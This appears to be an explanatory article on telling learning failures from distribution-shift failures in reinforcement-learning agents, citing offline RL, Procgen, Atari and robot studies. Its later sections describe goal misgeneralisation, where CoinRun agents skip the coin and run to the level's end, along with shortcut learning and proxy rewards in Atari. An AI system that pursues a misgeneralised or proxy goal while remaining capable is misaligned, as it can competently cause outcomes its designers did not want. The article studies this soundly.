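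Part of AWR's weakness is that it can only average recorded actions. If the data for some state contain pushes of −0.2 and 0.3, AWR's average action must lie between them, even if the value function keeps rising up to 0.8. DDPG+BC can move a little beyond 0.3. AWR also weights each recorded action by

$$e^{\alpha(Q(s,a) - V(s))}$$

where a larger $\alpha$ gives more emphasis to high advantages. An action with an exponent of 10 counts almost 3,000 times as much as one with an exponent of 2, so a few examples can dominate and the policy overfits. And since the weight is always positive, AWR makes even bad recorded actions more likely unless better ones compete with them.

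These comparisons concern continuous actions. When there are only a few actions, the agent can take the one with the highest value, so it needs no separate policy.

### Measuring errors in three places

To study generalisation, Park and colleagues compared each learned policy $\pi$ with an expert policy $\pi^*$. They measured the squared difference between the actions the two would choose, averaged over three sets of states:

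$$\text{Training error} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D_{train}}\big[(\pi(s)-\pi^*(s))^2\big]$$

$$\text{Validation error} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D_{val}}\big[(\pi(s)-\pi^*(s))^2\big]$$

$$\text{Evaluation error} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p^\pi}\big[(\pi(s)-\pi^*(s))^2\big]$$

The training states came from 95% of the recorded episodes, and the validation states from the other 5%. The evaluation states were those the policy visited when it ran. A policy that had memorised its data would have a low training error and a high validation error. A policy with low training and validation errors but a high evaluation error does well in the dataset's states but badly in the states its own actions lead to.

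Researchers trained IQL agents offline on six tasks and then let them continue learning online. Two tasks involved a four-legged robot in mazes, one was set in a kitchen, and three involved a robotic hand that handled a pen, a hammer or a door. In many of the tasks, the evaluation error fell during online training while the training and validation errors stayed flat. The evaluation error was also the best predictor of the agents' scores.

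This pattern makes sense if the policy had already learned most of what it could about the recorded states from the offline data. Online practice adds data from the states the policy itself visits, so it improves in those states, much as in DAgger. If scores rise while errors on the recorded states stay the same, those errors do not seem to have limited the agent's scores. Park and colleagues concluded that offline algorithms may already be very good inside the data's distribution and that generalisation at test time is often the main limit.

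### How much the flat curves prove

The error curve may be flat because of the extraction method rather than because the policy has nothing left to learn. The online experiments used AWR, which the same paper advises against. AWR keeps copying the recorded actions in the recorded states, so it could keep the training error flat even if the values there improved. Repeating the experiments with DDPG+BC would help show whether the policy could improve further with a different method.

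The evaluation error can also fall without the policy improving in most of the states it is tested on. Suppose a policy has an error of 0.01 in familiar states and 1 in unfamiliar ones, and the agent spends half its time in each. The evaluation error is about 0.51. If online training corrects a single decision that usually led the agent into unfamiliar states, and the agent now spends only 10% of its time there, the evaluation error falls to about 0.11, even though the policy is just as bad in those states as before. The corrected decision might even be in a familiar state, where one correction would barely change the average error.

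Comparing a policy's actions with a single expert's is also unreliable when more than one action is optimal. Suppose a robot can avoid an obstacle by steering fully left (−1) or fully right (+1), and the expert goes right. A policy that goes left has an error of 4 but no regret, while one that drives straight into the obstacle has an error of only 1. In states like this, a policy can improve without its error falling, or get worse while its error falls.

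Park and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest scoring actions by their value under an optimal policy instead. They also note that the experts may not be optimal. They trained some of the experts themselves, including maze experts that practised from starting points all over the maze. Evaluation error did correlate strongly with actual performance, so the measure was useful on these six tasks, but this could differ for tasks with several equally good solutions.

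A separate experiment gives cleaner evidence. The researchers trained two policies for the maze robot by behavioural cloning on the same data, changing only how the input represented the robot's position. One policy received the two coordinates directly, and the other received 32 smooth functions of each coordinate, which carry the same information. The policies had almost identical training and validation errors, but the one given the smooth functions had a much lower evaluation error and a much better score. Neither value estimates nor policy extraction can explain the difference, because the experiment used no value function.

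This is strong evidence that generalisation to new states can determine performance, at least in this maze. A year later, the horizon-reduction study, which shares several researchers with this one, provided evidence against the broader claim that offline algorithms already learn well within their data. Standard algorithms failed on long tasks even when trained on a billion transitions, and the researchers had tried to rule out poor data coverage as the cause.

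### Noisier data and corrections at test time

If unfamiliar states are the problem, it may be worth collecting data that covers more states, even if the behaviour is worse. Park and colleagues tested this in a maze and in the pen task by adding different amounts of random noise to an expert's actions during data collection. More noise made the recorded actions worse but the data broader, and performance generally improved. They recommend broad coverage around the states that a good policy is likely to visit, rather than perfect demonstrations.

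The noise also made the recorded actions more varied in each state, which could improve the value function's estimates of how good the alternatives are. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of seeing more states from that of seeing more actions. In the maze, with little data, DDPG+BC did better than AWR, which failed to make full use of the value function, so the extraction method affected how much the broader data helped.

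When collecting more data isn't possible, the agent can adjust its behaviour while it runs. The simpler of the two corrections they propose, OPEX, takes the action $a$ that the policy chooses and moves it in the direction that most increases the estimated value:

$$a \leftarrow a + \beta \nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

If the policy chooses a push of 0.2, the slope of the value estimate is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.3, the agent pushes with 0.35 instead. The network's weights stay the same. The other correction, test-time training, updates the policy's weights using the states it visits, with a penalty for moving too far from the original policy. It needs no new rewards because the value function stays frozen.

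Across eight tasks, both corrections often beat ordinary IQL and SfBC, sometimes by a wide margin. Park and colleagues interpret this as better generalisation to test states. But the agents again used AWR, and following the value function more closely should help an AWR policy in familiar states too. Test-time training also used more policy updates, up to two million in total, compared with at most one million for the other methods. Applying OPEX only in states close to the dataset, and then only in states far from it, could show whether the gain came from new states.

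Both corrections depend on the value function being more reliable than the policy in unfamiliar states, although both learned from the same dataset. Where the value function gives a bad action a high value, following it more closely will make the agent worse. The value estimates were far too high in Amidar and much too low for some of the humanoids. OPEX uses only the slope of the value function with respect to the action, so an error that is the same for every action in a state would do no harm, but the errors may differ between actions.

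## Which tests tell the two failures apart?

An engineer with a disappointing test score can use six tests to narrow down the cause. The score needs checking first, because a low score may not indicate a failure. It then makes sense to run the tests that only evaluate the existing policy, since they take much less compute than tests that train new ones.

### Less reward to collect

Suppose a policy scores 95 on its training levels, where the best possible return is 100, and 36 on new levels, where the best possible return is 40. Its raw score has dropped by more than 60%, but it still gets 90% of the best possible return. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) similarly warns that changing the physics of Pendulum, a simple balancing task, can lower the return of even an optimal agent, and that an extreme change can make the task impossible.

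The remedy is to compare the policy with a reference policy on the same levels. *Tape* (2026), a benchmark in which the rules change between training and test, divides an agent's score by a planner's and calls for re-estimating the planner's score whenever the test condition changes. The planner has a limited budget, so an agent can score above 100%. Published maximum scores can also be unreliable references. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the maximum used to normalise Procgen scores can be far from what the best algorithms achieve.

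Simple division also breaks down when returns are negative. If each step costs 1 point, a policy that takes 200 steps to reach the goal gets −200 and a reference that takes 100 gets −100, so the worse policy has a ratio of 2. Measuring both from a random policy's return avoids this:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{J(\pi) - J_{random}}{J_{ref} - J_{random}}$$

If the random policy gets −1,000, the slower policy scores 800/900, or 0.89.

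Even a normalised score does not show whether the new condition is harder to learn. A planner might do equally well on old and new levels while the learning algorithm can learn only the old ones, so testing for this requires training the algorithm on the new levels.

### Training tasks, level by level

A low normalised score on the training tasks indicates a learning failure. If nobody knows the best possible return, Benjamins and colleagues suggest training a separate specialist agent on each task and using its return instead. If the specialist falls short of the best possible return, the policy's regret will look smaller than it is.

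Scoring each level separately helps tell the two failures apart, because an average can hide a complete failure on one level. A policy that always solves 19 of 20 levels and never solves the last one averages 0.95. If the test contains many levels like the last one, the average will fall sharply even though the policy has encountered nothing new.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, found a case like this in language models. They trained each of five models on maths problems of a single difficulty level, then tested every model on all five levels. The models' overall averages were nearly identical, but the gap between the model trained on each level and the others widened as the problems got harder.

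When a training score is low, intermediate milestones help show where progress stops. In *FARL*, Jin, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used them in DoorKey, a grid task in which an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach the exit. Agents designed by Eureka, an automated method for writing reward functions, picked up the key in 88% of episodes and opened the door in 85%, but never reached the exit. Their final score was zero. An agent that never finds the key would also score zero, but it would need a different repair.

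### New tasks from the same distribution

If the policy does well in training, the next step is to test it on new levels from the same generator. A large drop in performance means that it has overfitted its training levels, since nobody has yet changed the colours, the physics or the source of the levels. Such overfitting is common because, as *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out, agents usually train on orders of magnitude fewer levels than a supervised model has training examples.

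Chance can produce a misleading drop in performance on new levels. With 100 new levels and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and differences between training runs add to it. Testing two policies on the same levels makes the comparison between them more reliable. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) compares an adapted controller with the original on the same 30 random seeds in each condition, using a simulated walker whose torso becomes three or five times heavier. Training levels and new levels cannot be paired in this way, so the reference policy's scores are needed to check whether one set is easier.

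### Restarts from chosen states

The decisive mistake may come long before an episode ends. To find it, the engineer can save the simulator's state at several points in a failed episode, run the policy repeatedly from each one and count the successes. If the policy succeeds in 85% of runs from step 5 but 20% from step 10, the mistake probably lies between those steps. With 20 runs from each step, the standard errors are about 8 and 9 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a drop this large but not a small one.

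If the state at step 5 was common in training, the policy made a bad choice in a familiar situation. If the policy had already left its usual states by then, a shift failure is more likely. Running a stronger policy from step 10 shows whether the episode was still recoverable. This second policy is essential if the game and the original policy are both deterministic, because restarting the original would repeat the same failure every time.

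Reading a record of the episode is a poor substitute for restarting it. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compares the two as ways to decide when an agent should abandon a run and start again with its remaining budget. Deciding from measured chances of success would raise expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while deciding from AI judges' opinions of where the run went wrong would lower it by 0.03 to 0.08. The comparison favours the measured chances, because it assumes that using them would never interrupt a run that was going to succeed, but counts such interruptions against the judges. However, the judges also did badly on failed runs alone. One of them, OpenAI's o3, waited 44 steps on average, while the best restart points came after about seven.

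A restart can also test recovery. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tests agents that operate computer software by starting them in error states built from their own runs. It pairs each error state with a target state that is reachable from it, so a failure can't be due to a dead end. If an agent has a memory, the engineer must restore that as well as the environment, or the restart itself will introduce a change.

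Another option is to edit the start state. In an example from *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023), a robot trained on ceramic and metal mugs crashes when it has to fetch a glass one. A person demonstrates the task once, and the method then searches for the smallest edit to the scene that makes the policy's actions match the demonstration. If changing the glass to ceramic is enough, the material caused the failure. The method compares actions rather than success because some edits, such as removing an obstacle, could restore success just by making the task easier. The search covers only a known list of features, such as colour and shape, so it will miss a cause that isn't on the list.

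### Retraining on the test condition

The retraining control trains a new agent from scratch on the test condition, using the same architecture and algorithm. A high score shows that this setup can learn the task, so the original policy failed because of what it had trained on. The new agent should be trained on some levels from the test condition and tested on others, because otherwise it might succeed by memorising them.

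A low score is harder to interpret. The condition may be too difficult for this algorithm, or the retraining run may have gone wrong, as seems to have happened to the Amidar agent that trained with fewer enemies. In DoorKey, Jin and colleagues raised the completion rate from 20% to 100% by changing only the learning algorithm and its settings, while keeping the observations, reward and exploration method fixed. Stopping training early can also mislead. One of their designs succeeded in 80% of episodes after 75,000 steps but 5% after 300,000, while another rose from 8% to over 99% in half that time.

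Chen and colleagues applied the control to language models, comparing models trained on a benchmark's training questions with models trained directly on its test questions. Their measure is the relative gap between the two on the test questions:

$$\mathrm{OPG} = \frac{P_{test\text{-}trained} - P_{train\text{-}trained}}{P_{test\text{-}trained}}$$

With reinforcement learning, the gap was about 1% or less on all four benchmarks. Chen and colleagues conclude that the usual split between training and test questions no longer reveals much about generalisation.

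The strength of that evidence depends on how much the models learned. On the MATH benchmark, the smaller model scored 62.2% before this training and 64.6% after training on either set, so its gap would have been only 3.7% even with no training. The larger model's results on HeadQA, a set of healthcare questions, are a better test. Training on the training questions raised its score from 52.2% to 75.2%, almost as much as training on the test questions, which raised it to 75.6%.

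The control can fail with supervised training. On MATH, supervised training on the test questions lowered the smaller model's score from 62.2% to 40.0%. The 40.0% is clearly not an upper limit on performance, so the large gaps reported for supervised training are hard to interpret.

### Joint training on old and new conditions

An agent that can learn each condition separately may still fail to learn both together. Joint training tests for this by training one network on a mixture of the two conditions.

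Benjamins and colleagues ran this test in CartPole, where an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They drew 64 pole lengths, trained a specialist on each, and trained one general agent on all of them in turn without telling it the length. The general agent completed about 40% fewer episodes than the specialists. If every agent gets the same number of training steps, the general agent also gets 1/64 as much practice on each length as a specialist, so training it for longer is a useful extra check.

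An agent that lacks information about its conditions may be unable to succeed however long it trains. Benjamins and colleagues prove that two conditions either share an optimal policy or have a conflict state, where the best action differs between them. An optimal policy for one condition can be extended with the best actions for states that occur only in the other. The extended policy is optimal for both unless some shared state needs different actions. For example, one action might earn 10 and the other 1, with the rewards swapped in the second condition. If the conditions are equally common, an agent that cannot tell them apart averages 5.5, or 0.55 of the best score, no matter how large its network is.

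Adding the varying condition to the agent's input tests for this problem. On a simulated walker moving through fluids of varying thickness, the extra input made learning faster and raised the final score. It made no meaningful difference on Pendulum with varying pole lengths. On the walker, supplying every physical parameter, including those that never changed, produced worse test results than supplying only the one that varied, so a poor choice of inputs can hide the benefit.

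### Separate curves for tasks, data and parameters

It is also worth varying the number of training tasks, the data per task and the size of the network separately. Hidaoui and colleagues did this with simulated warehouse robots:

- Going from one training task to eight raised the score on unseen tasks almost steadily but lowered the score on the training tasks.
- Adding data for the same tasks raised the training score, while the test score levelled off.
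- Enlarging the network from 116,000 to 13 million parameters raised both scores.

Adding tasks also added data, but the second result suggests that the extra data alone would not have produced the improvement on unseen tasks. Hidaoui and colleagues attribute the falling training score to limited network capacity, and the gains from larger networks support this. However, they divided each training batch equally among the tasks. Unless the number of updates also grew, each of the eight tasks got an eighth of the training that a single task would have had. Training the original network for longer on all eight would distinguish limited capacity from too little training on each task.

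### One case, two outcomes

Suppose a maze agent has a normalised score of 0.95 in training and 0.30 on new layouts from a different generator. An agent retrained on some of the new layouts scores 0.92 on the rest. Retraining recovers 0.62 of the 0.65 drop, so the new layouts are about as learnable as the old ones. The original agent failed because it had not trained on layouts similar enough to these.

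The engineer then trains one network on old and new layouts together and tests it on equal numbers of unseen layouts of both kinds. If the average score is 0.90 and no score can exceed 1, neither kind can average below 0.80, so the same architecture and algorithm can handle both. The obvious fix is then to add the new layouts to the training set.

If the average is 0.55, the diagnosis of the original agent does not change, but adding the new layouts won't be enough to fix it. The separate scores for old and new layouts can help explain why. If the network scores 0.95 on old layouts and 0.15 on new ones, it has mostly failed to learn the new ones, perhaps because they are rare in the training mixture. If it scores 0.55 on each, it may have found a compromise between the two sets.

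When the agent sees the whole maze, the picture shows which layout it is in, so missing information can't explain the failure. Longer training and a larger network are then worth trying. When the agent sees only a small patch, the same view may require different moves in different mazes, so memory or a label identifying the maze might help. If none of these changes works and the agent can recognise the type of layout at test time, two separate policies, one for each type, are a reasonable fallback.

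The table lists first fixes for this and other patterns, using normalised scores except in the first row.

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | First fix |
|---|---|---|
| Raw test score low, normalised score high | The test offers less reward | None needed |
| Low on most training tasks | Learning failure | Find where progress stops, then change exploration, algorithm or network |
| Low on a few training tasks and on similar test tasks | Uneven learning | More practice on those tasks |
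| High in training, low on new tasks from the same generator | Too few training tasks | More tasks from that generator |
| Low only on the changed condition, high after retraining and joint training | Shift failure | Add the changed condition to training |
| High after retraining, low after joint training until the agent gets a label | Missing information | A label or memory |
| High after retraining, low after joint training until the network grows | Too little capacity | A larger network |
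| Low on the changed condition and after retraining | The condition is hard for this algorithm, or retraining failed | Check the settings, train longer, then try another algorithm |

Each of these is only a first guess. A policy that scores well in training and badly in a test may also have learned a shortcut, which is a rule that depends on a feature that may not hold at test time.

### Weaker signals

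Engineers often have other measurements, such as errors in the value estimates, alarms from a novelty detector, or the distance between the network's internal representations of training and test states. These can suggest where to look, but they do not measure regret. Value errors ran in opposite directions in Amidar and on some of the humanoid robots, and a novelty detector might sound constantly for the four-legged Ant robot even though it coped well. A large distance between representations may reflect only a harmless change of colour. Comparing the policy's actions with an expert's is more direct but requires a good expert.

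Detecting a shift is also not the same as showing that it caused the loss. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a way to divide up the loss for supervised models. In their example, a model that predicts employment is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. They weight the data from both states towards the kinds of people common in both. Let $A$ be the model's error on this shared group with West Virginia's outcomes, and $B$ its error on the same group with Maryland's. Then

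$$L_{test} - L_{train} = (A - L_{train}) + (B - A) + (L_{test} - B)$$

The first bracket is large if Maryland has more of the familiar but difficult cases, and reweighting the old data may fix this. The middle one is large if similar people have different job prospects in the two states, so the model needs new labels or better inputs. The last is large if the model does badly on people who were rare or absent in West Virginia, and the remedy is to collect data on them.

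Suppose a model's error rises from 0.10 to 0.39, with $A = 0.12$ and $B = 0.13$. The three bracketed terms are then 0.02, 0.01 and 0.26, so nearly all the increase comes from unfamiliar cases. In reinforcement learning, this method would also count errors that began with a wrong move in a familiar state as errors caused by unfamiliar states.

### Can the robot ever succeed, and how often?

An average success rate of 50% could mean that a robot succeeds half the time from every starting position, or always from half of them and never from the rest. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, separate these cases by running a policy repeatedly from the same start. If $q(c)$ is its chance of success from start $c$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, averaged over starts, is

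$$P_k = \mathbb{E}_c\big[1 - (1 - q(c))^k\big]$$

They call $P_1$ reliability and, for large $k$, they call $P_k$ coverage. Coverage here means the share of starts that the policy solves at least once, not how much of the test its training data covers.

Reliability can rise while coverage falls. Suppose two starts are equally common, and an early version of a policy succeeds from them with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, while a later version succeeds with probabilities 0.7 and 0.

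| | Average success, one attempt | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Later version | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Sun and colleagues saw this pattern while training robot policies to copy demonstrations. In a simulated threading task, they tested versions of a policy 32 times from each of 500 starts. Late in training, the share of starts with many successes grew, but so did the share with none. Success may still be possible from a start with no successes in 32 attempts, since a policy with a 9% chance per attempt would fail all 32 about one time in 20.

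Validation loss does not show this change because it averages over many actions. Suppose four sampled actions have errors of 1, 5, 9 and 13 early in training, and 4, 5, 5 and 6 later. The average falls from 7 to 5, but the best sample gets worse. Sun and colleagues looked at the whole range of errors on held-out demonstrations. The lowest errors reached their minimum early and then rose, while the highest kept falling. Selecting by the best sample alone favours versions so early in training that they cannot act consistently for a whole episode. Sun and colleagues instead score the lower and upper halves of the range separately, judge each version by the worse of its two scores, and pick the version that does best.

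The rise in the lowest errors seems to be due to overfitting. Two policies trained on separate sets of 200 demonstrations agreed increasingly on held-out inputs at first, then agreed less as each fitted its own set. Held-out error also rose more in situations that were rare in the demonstrations. A version with lower coverage has therefore probably lost some of its ability to generalise, even if its average success is still improving.

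Coverage affects later training. The researchers compared the final version with an earlier one that had similar average success but higher coverage. They collected the same number of attempts from each, added the successful ones to the demonstrations and trained new policies. On the threading task, the policy trained with the earlier version's data succeeded in 37% of single attempts, compared with 32% for the policy trained with the final version's data. Reinforcement learning also worked better when it started from the earlier version. But when the researchers tried even earlier versions with lower average success, the best starting point depended on the task and the amount of further training.

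They also trained a real robot on 680 demonstrations of pushing a T-shaped block, and made five attempts from each of 20 starts. The version their rule chose, from epoch 46, beat the final version, from epoch 200, by 10 percentage points on single attempts and by 20 points on succeeding at least once in five. With only 20 starts, the 20-point difference amounts to four starts.

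## Can a policy score well in training and still have learned the wrong rule?

Policies that follow different rules can get the same high training score, which all the tests above use as a sign that a policy has learned its training tasks. In the five-by-five maze, one policy might head for the goal wherever it is, another might head for the top-right corner, and a third might press "right" four times and then "up" until the episode ends. The table gives their returns with $\gamma = 0.9$, in the usual maze and after two changes.

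| Rule | Usual maze | Agent starts at the dead end | Goal moves to the dead end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head for the goal | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Head for the top-right corner | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Right four times, then up | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |

A sceptic could object that this undermines the distinction between learning failure and shift failure. If all three policies count as having learned the maze, then "learned the task" means only "scored well in training". They could say instead that the second and third policies never learned the task, and that their failures after the changes are learning failures that did not show up in the training score.

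The distinction is still useful because it helps us predict which repairs will work. None of the three policies has any regret in the usual maze, so more training there would not push them towards a different rule. A few mazes with the goal elsewhere would penalise the second and third rules. An agent with high regret in the usual maze may improve with more practice there, but new mazes would probably only add tasks that it fails.

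The objection does show that the training score alone can't predict what a policy will do elsewhere. When several rules score equally well, factors such as the network's architecture, the learning algorithm or earlier training determine which one the policy learns. An engineer can therefore sometimes fix a failure under distribution shift without new data, by changing one of these factors so that training favours a better rule.

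### A coin that is always in the same place

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave an early demonstration with the platform game CoinRun. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. At test time, the researchers put it in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

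Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills but acts as if it had a different goal. In a capability failure, the agent dies or gets stuck. Both failures can produce a score of zero, so an evaluator has to look at what the agent did to tell them apart. The researchers argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach very bad states.

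They also proposed a formal test of whether an agent's path looks more like the pursuit of some goal or the output of a fixed, unoptimised policy. In a small grid, one policy walked to where the goal used to be, and the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting position changed. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

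Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made goal misgeneralisation much rarer, and more randomisation reduced it further. The distinction predicts this, since the researchers changed only the training levels. The original levels already varied in other ways, but not in the coin's placement, which is what separates "get the coin" from "go right".

Exactly which rule the agents had learned is less clear. Even without any randomly placed coins in training, they hit the coin more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. PPO trains a critic as well as a policy, and the two had learned to rely on different features of the same levels. The critic's value estimates were highest when the agent stood next to the end wall, with or without a coin. But when the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it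 reached the wall.

### How rare can the informative levels be?

A training level can correct a wrong goal only if pursuing that goal there earns less reward than pursuing the right one. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call such levels "distinguishing levels" in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* and analyse what can go wrong when they are rare.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a policy that perfectly pursues the wrong goal is also optimal for the right goal on all training levels except a fraction $\alpha$, the distinguishing levels. This policy has zero regret on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average training regret is at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$ and training can stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best score, it can stop at the policy that pursues the wrong goal.

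Suppose a fraction $\beta$ of the test levels are distinguishing, and the policy loses more than $C$ on each. Its average test regret is then more than $\beta C$. With $\alpha = \varepsilon = 0.02$, $\beta = 1$ and $C = 0.8$, a policy within 0.02 of the best training score can have a test regret above 0.8.

The theorem shows only that training could produce such a policy. In CoinRun, 2% of levels made a large difference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that the problem disappears if training brings the worst regret over all possible levels within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum. Current methods only approximate this, and their agents sometimes still pursue the wrong goal.

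### Atari games made easier

Langosco and colleagues placed the coin to make a shortcut possible. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for shortcuts in agents trained on ordinary Atari games. They altered values in the games' memory during play, mostly to make the games easier or to change only their appearance.

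The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original games. The study covered DQN, three of its variants (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, which gathers experience on many machines at once. In the table, the score before each arrow is from the original game and the score after it is from the changed one. Each score is an average over the middle half of the results, which limits the effect of a few unusual episodes.

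| Change | M-DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 20 → −16 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 34 → 0.4 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,588 → 81 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Frostbite: ice floes line up and stay still | 8,349 → 28 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Boxing: player turns red | 95 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
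| Breakout: all blocks turn red | 284 → 261 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 284 → 15 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |

IMPALA performed best, and its typical score across the changed games stayed above the expert human benchmark. But it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games that the researchers also tested on people.

The paper lists 128 participants in the human study in one count and 134 in another. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a changed version for 15. Average scores were higher on the changed version for 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and more clearly on Ms Pac-Man, where it altered the maze.

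When an agent does badly on a harder game, the difficulty may be the cause, so Blüml and colleagues chose easier games. In ordinary Pong, the built-in opponent moves up and down with the ball, so an agent can position its own paddle by watching the opponent's. This shortcut stops working when the opponent stands still. Maps of the pixels that influence the network would not reveal the shortcut, because they highlight the ball and both paddles.

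The human results are good evidence that most of the changes made the games easier, but they are not a fair comparison with the agents, because people could keep learning while they played the changed game and the agents' weights were frozen. People also always played the changed game last, so some of their improvement may have come from practice.

### A shortcut or an unfamiliar screen?

An agent could also fail because it doesn't recognise what is on the changed screen, as seems to have happened in Breakout. Turning the blocks red made little difference to PPO, but turning the ball and paddle red cut its score from 391 to 4. Even a policy that had learned to follow the ball would fail if its network could no longer find the ball.

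Blüml and colleagues tested agents that receive a description of the objects, or an image with the background removed, instead of the raw screen. Colour changes had very little effect on these agents, which supports the idea that recognition was the problem in those cases. But most gameplay changes still caused large drops in performance. The best of these agents used decision trees and lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games.

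An agent can recognise every object and still face an unfamiliar arrangement of them. In the changed version of Pong, the opponent's paddle is often far from the height of the ball, which rarely happens in the original. A low score could mean that the agent uses the shortcut of following the opponent's paddle, or that the new arrangement has disrupted a policy that normally follows the ball. Recording the agent's movements would help separate these explanations, since an agent that uses the shortcut should line up with the opponent's paddle even when the ball is elsewhere. Earlier work that Blüml and colleagues cite supports the shortcut explanation, as it found that symbolic agents, which use explicit rules, also relied on the opponent's position in Pong.

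Another possibility is that the algorithm can't learn the changed game at all. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, included a retraining control. The table shows the average scores of PPO agents trained on 10 million frames and of people who had practised the original game.

| Change | PPO in the original game | Same agent in the changed game | PPO trained on the changed game | People in the changed game |
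|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still | 16 | −13 | 18 | −12 |
| Ms Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 6,149 |
| Boxing: player has one arm | 91 | 2 | 82 | −13 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 50,000 |

In Pong, Ms Pac-Man and Boxing, agents trained on the changed game did about as well as the original agents had done on the original game, so the original agents' low scores on the changed games are shift failures. People did not get worse at Pong when the opponent stood still, but they had been poor at it to begin with and scored no better than the agent that had lost its cue.

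In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, even the agents trained on the changed game scored nothing, so a shortcut can't be the whole explanation. A player in Kangaroo earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and climbing to the baby kangaroo. Without the monkeys, an agent that moves at random scores zero and has no early reward to learn from. The zero scores look like a learning failure caused by poor exploration, although these agents trained for only 10 million frames, which is a short run. The 2025 agents trained for 20 times as long, but only on the original games.

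The rule agents learn in Kangaroo is also hard to call wrong. Blüml and colleagues point out that agents there prioritise punching enemies over rescuing the baby. The original game awards points for punching, so these agents learned something the score rewards, even if a person would not consider it the aim of the game.

### When the best training policy has no second guess

An agent can also fail at test time without having learned a shortcut. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, showed this with a guessing game based on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. The agent sees a picture and guesses its label, losing 1 point for each wrong guess, until a correct guess ends the episode.

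The companion article *Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021) describes an agent that is uncertain whether a new picture shows a t-shirt or a coat. Suppose the chance of a t-shirt is 80%, the chance of a coat is 20%, and an episode ends after 20 guesses. The agent classifies every training picture correctly and with certainty, so how it behaves when uncertain makes no difference in training.

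| What the agent does when unsure | Return on training pictures | Expected return on the new picture |
|---|---|---|
| Always guesses "t-shirt" | 0 | −4.0 |
| Guesses "t-shirt" two times in three, with no memory | 0 | −0.8 |
| Guesses "t-shirt", then picks at random | 0 | −0.4 |
| Guesses "t-shirt", then "coat" | 0 | −0.2 |

The first agent is wrong 20 times in a row whenever the picture shows a coat, so it loses $0.2 \times 20 = 4$ points on average. The second needs an average of 1.5 guesses for a t-shirt and 3 for a coat, or 1.8 overall, of which 0.8 are wrong. No memoryless strategy does better, but an agent that remembers its mistakes can.

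Ghosh and colleagues trained a DQN agent on the full game, and it learned to repeat its first guess. They compared it with a version that guessed at random after a mistake and another that tried the labels in order of confidence. All three performed equally well in training, but the original agent did worst on new pictures.

The cause is that the training pictures do not settle how to label every new one. Many possible environments agree on the training set, and in some of them the new picture is a t-shirt and in others a coat. The agent has to act without knowing which environment it is in. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent can't see the whole state, and "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from limited knowledge. They prove that a policy's expected test return is

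$$\mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

where $D$ is the training data, $J_M(\pi)$ is the policy's return in environment $M$, and $P(M \mid D)$ is the probability of that environment given the data. The result assumes that the probabilities assigned before training were correct. In the example, always guessing "t-shirt" earns 0 in the first environment and −20 in the second, and the weighted average is −4. A different fixed guess is optimal in each environment, but guessing one label and then the other is best on average.

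The strategy that does best in training can even be the wrong one to start with. In another of their examples, a robot zookeeper can find the otters by reading a map or by looking through every window. Looking works 95% of the time in any zoo. The robot has learned to read the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so reading the map works 5 percentage points more often there. If it can read only 80% of new maps correctly, reading the map works 15 points less often than looking in new zoos.

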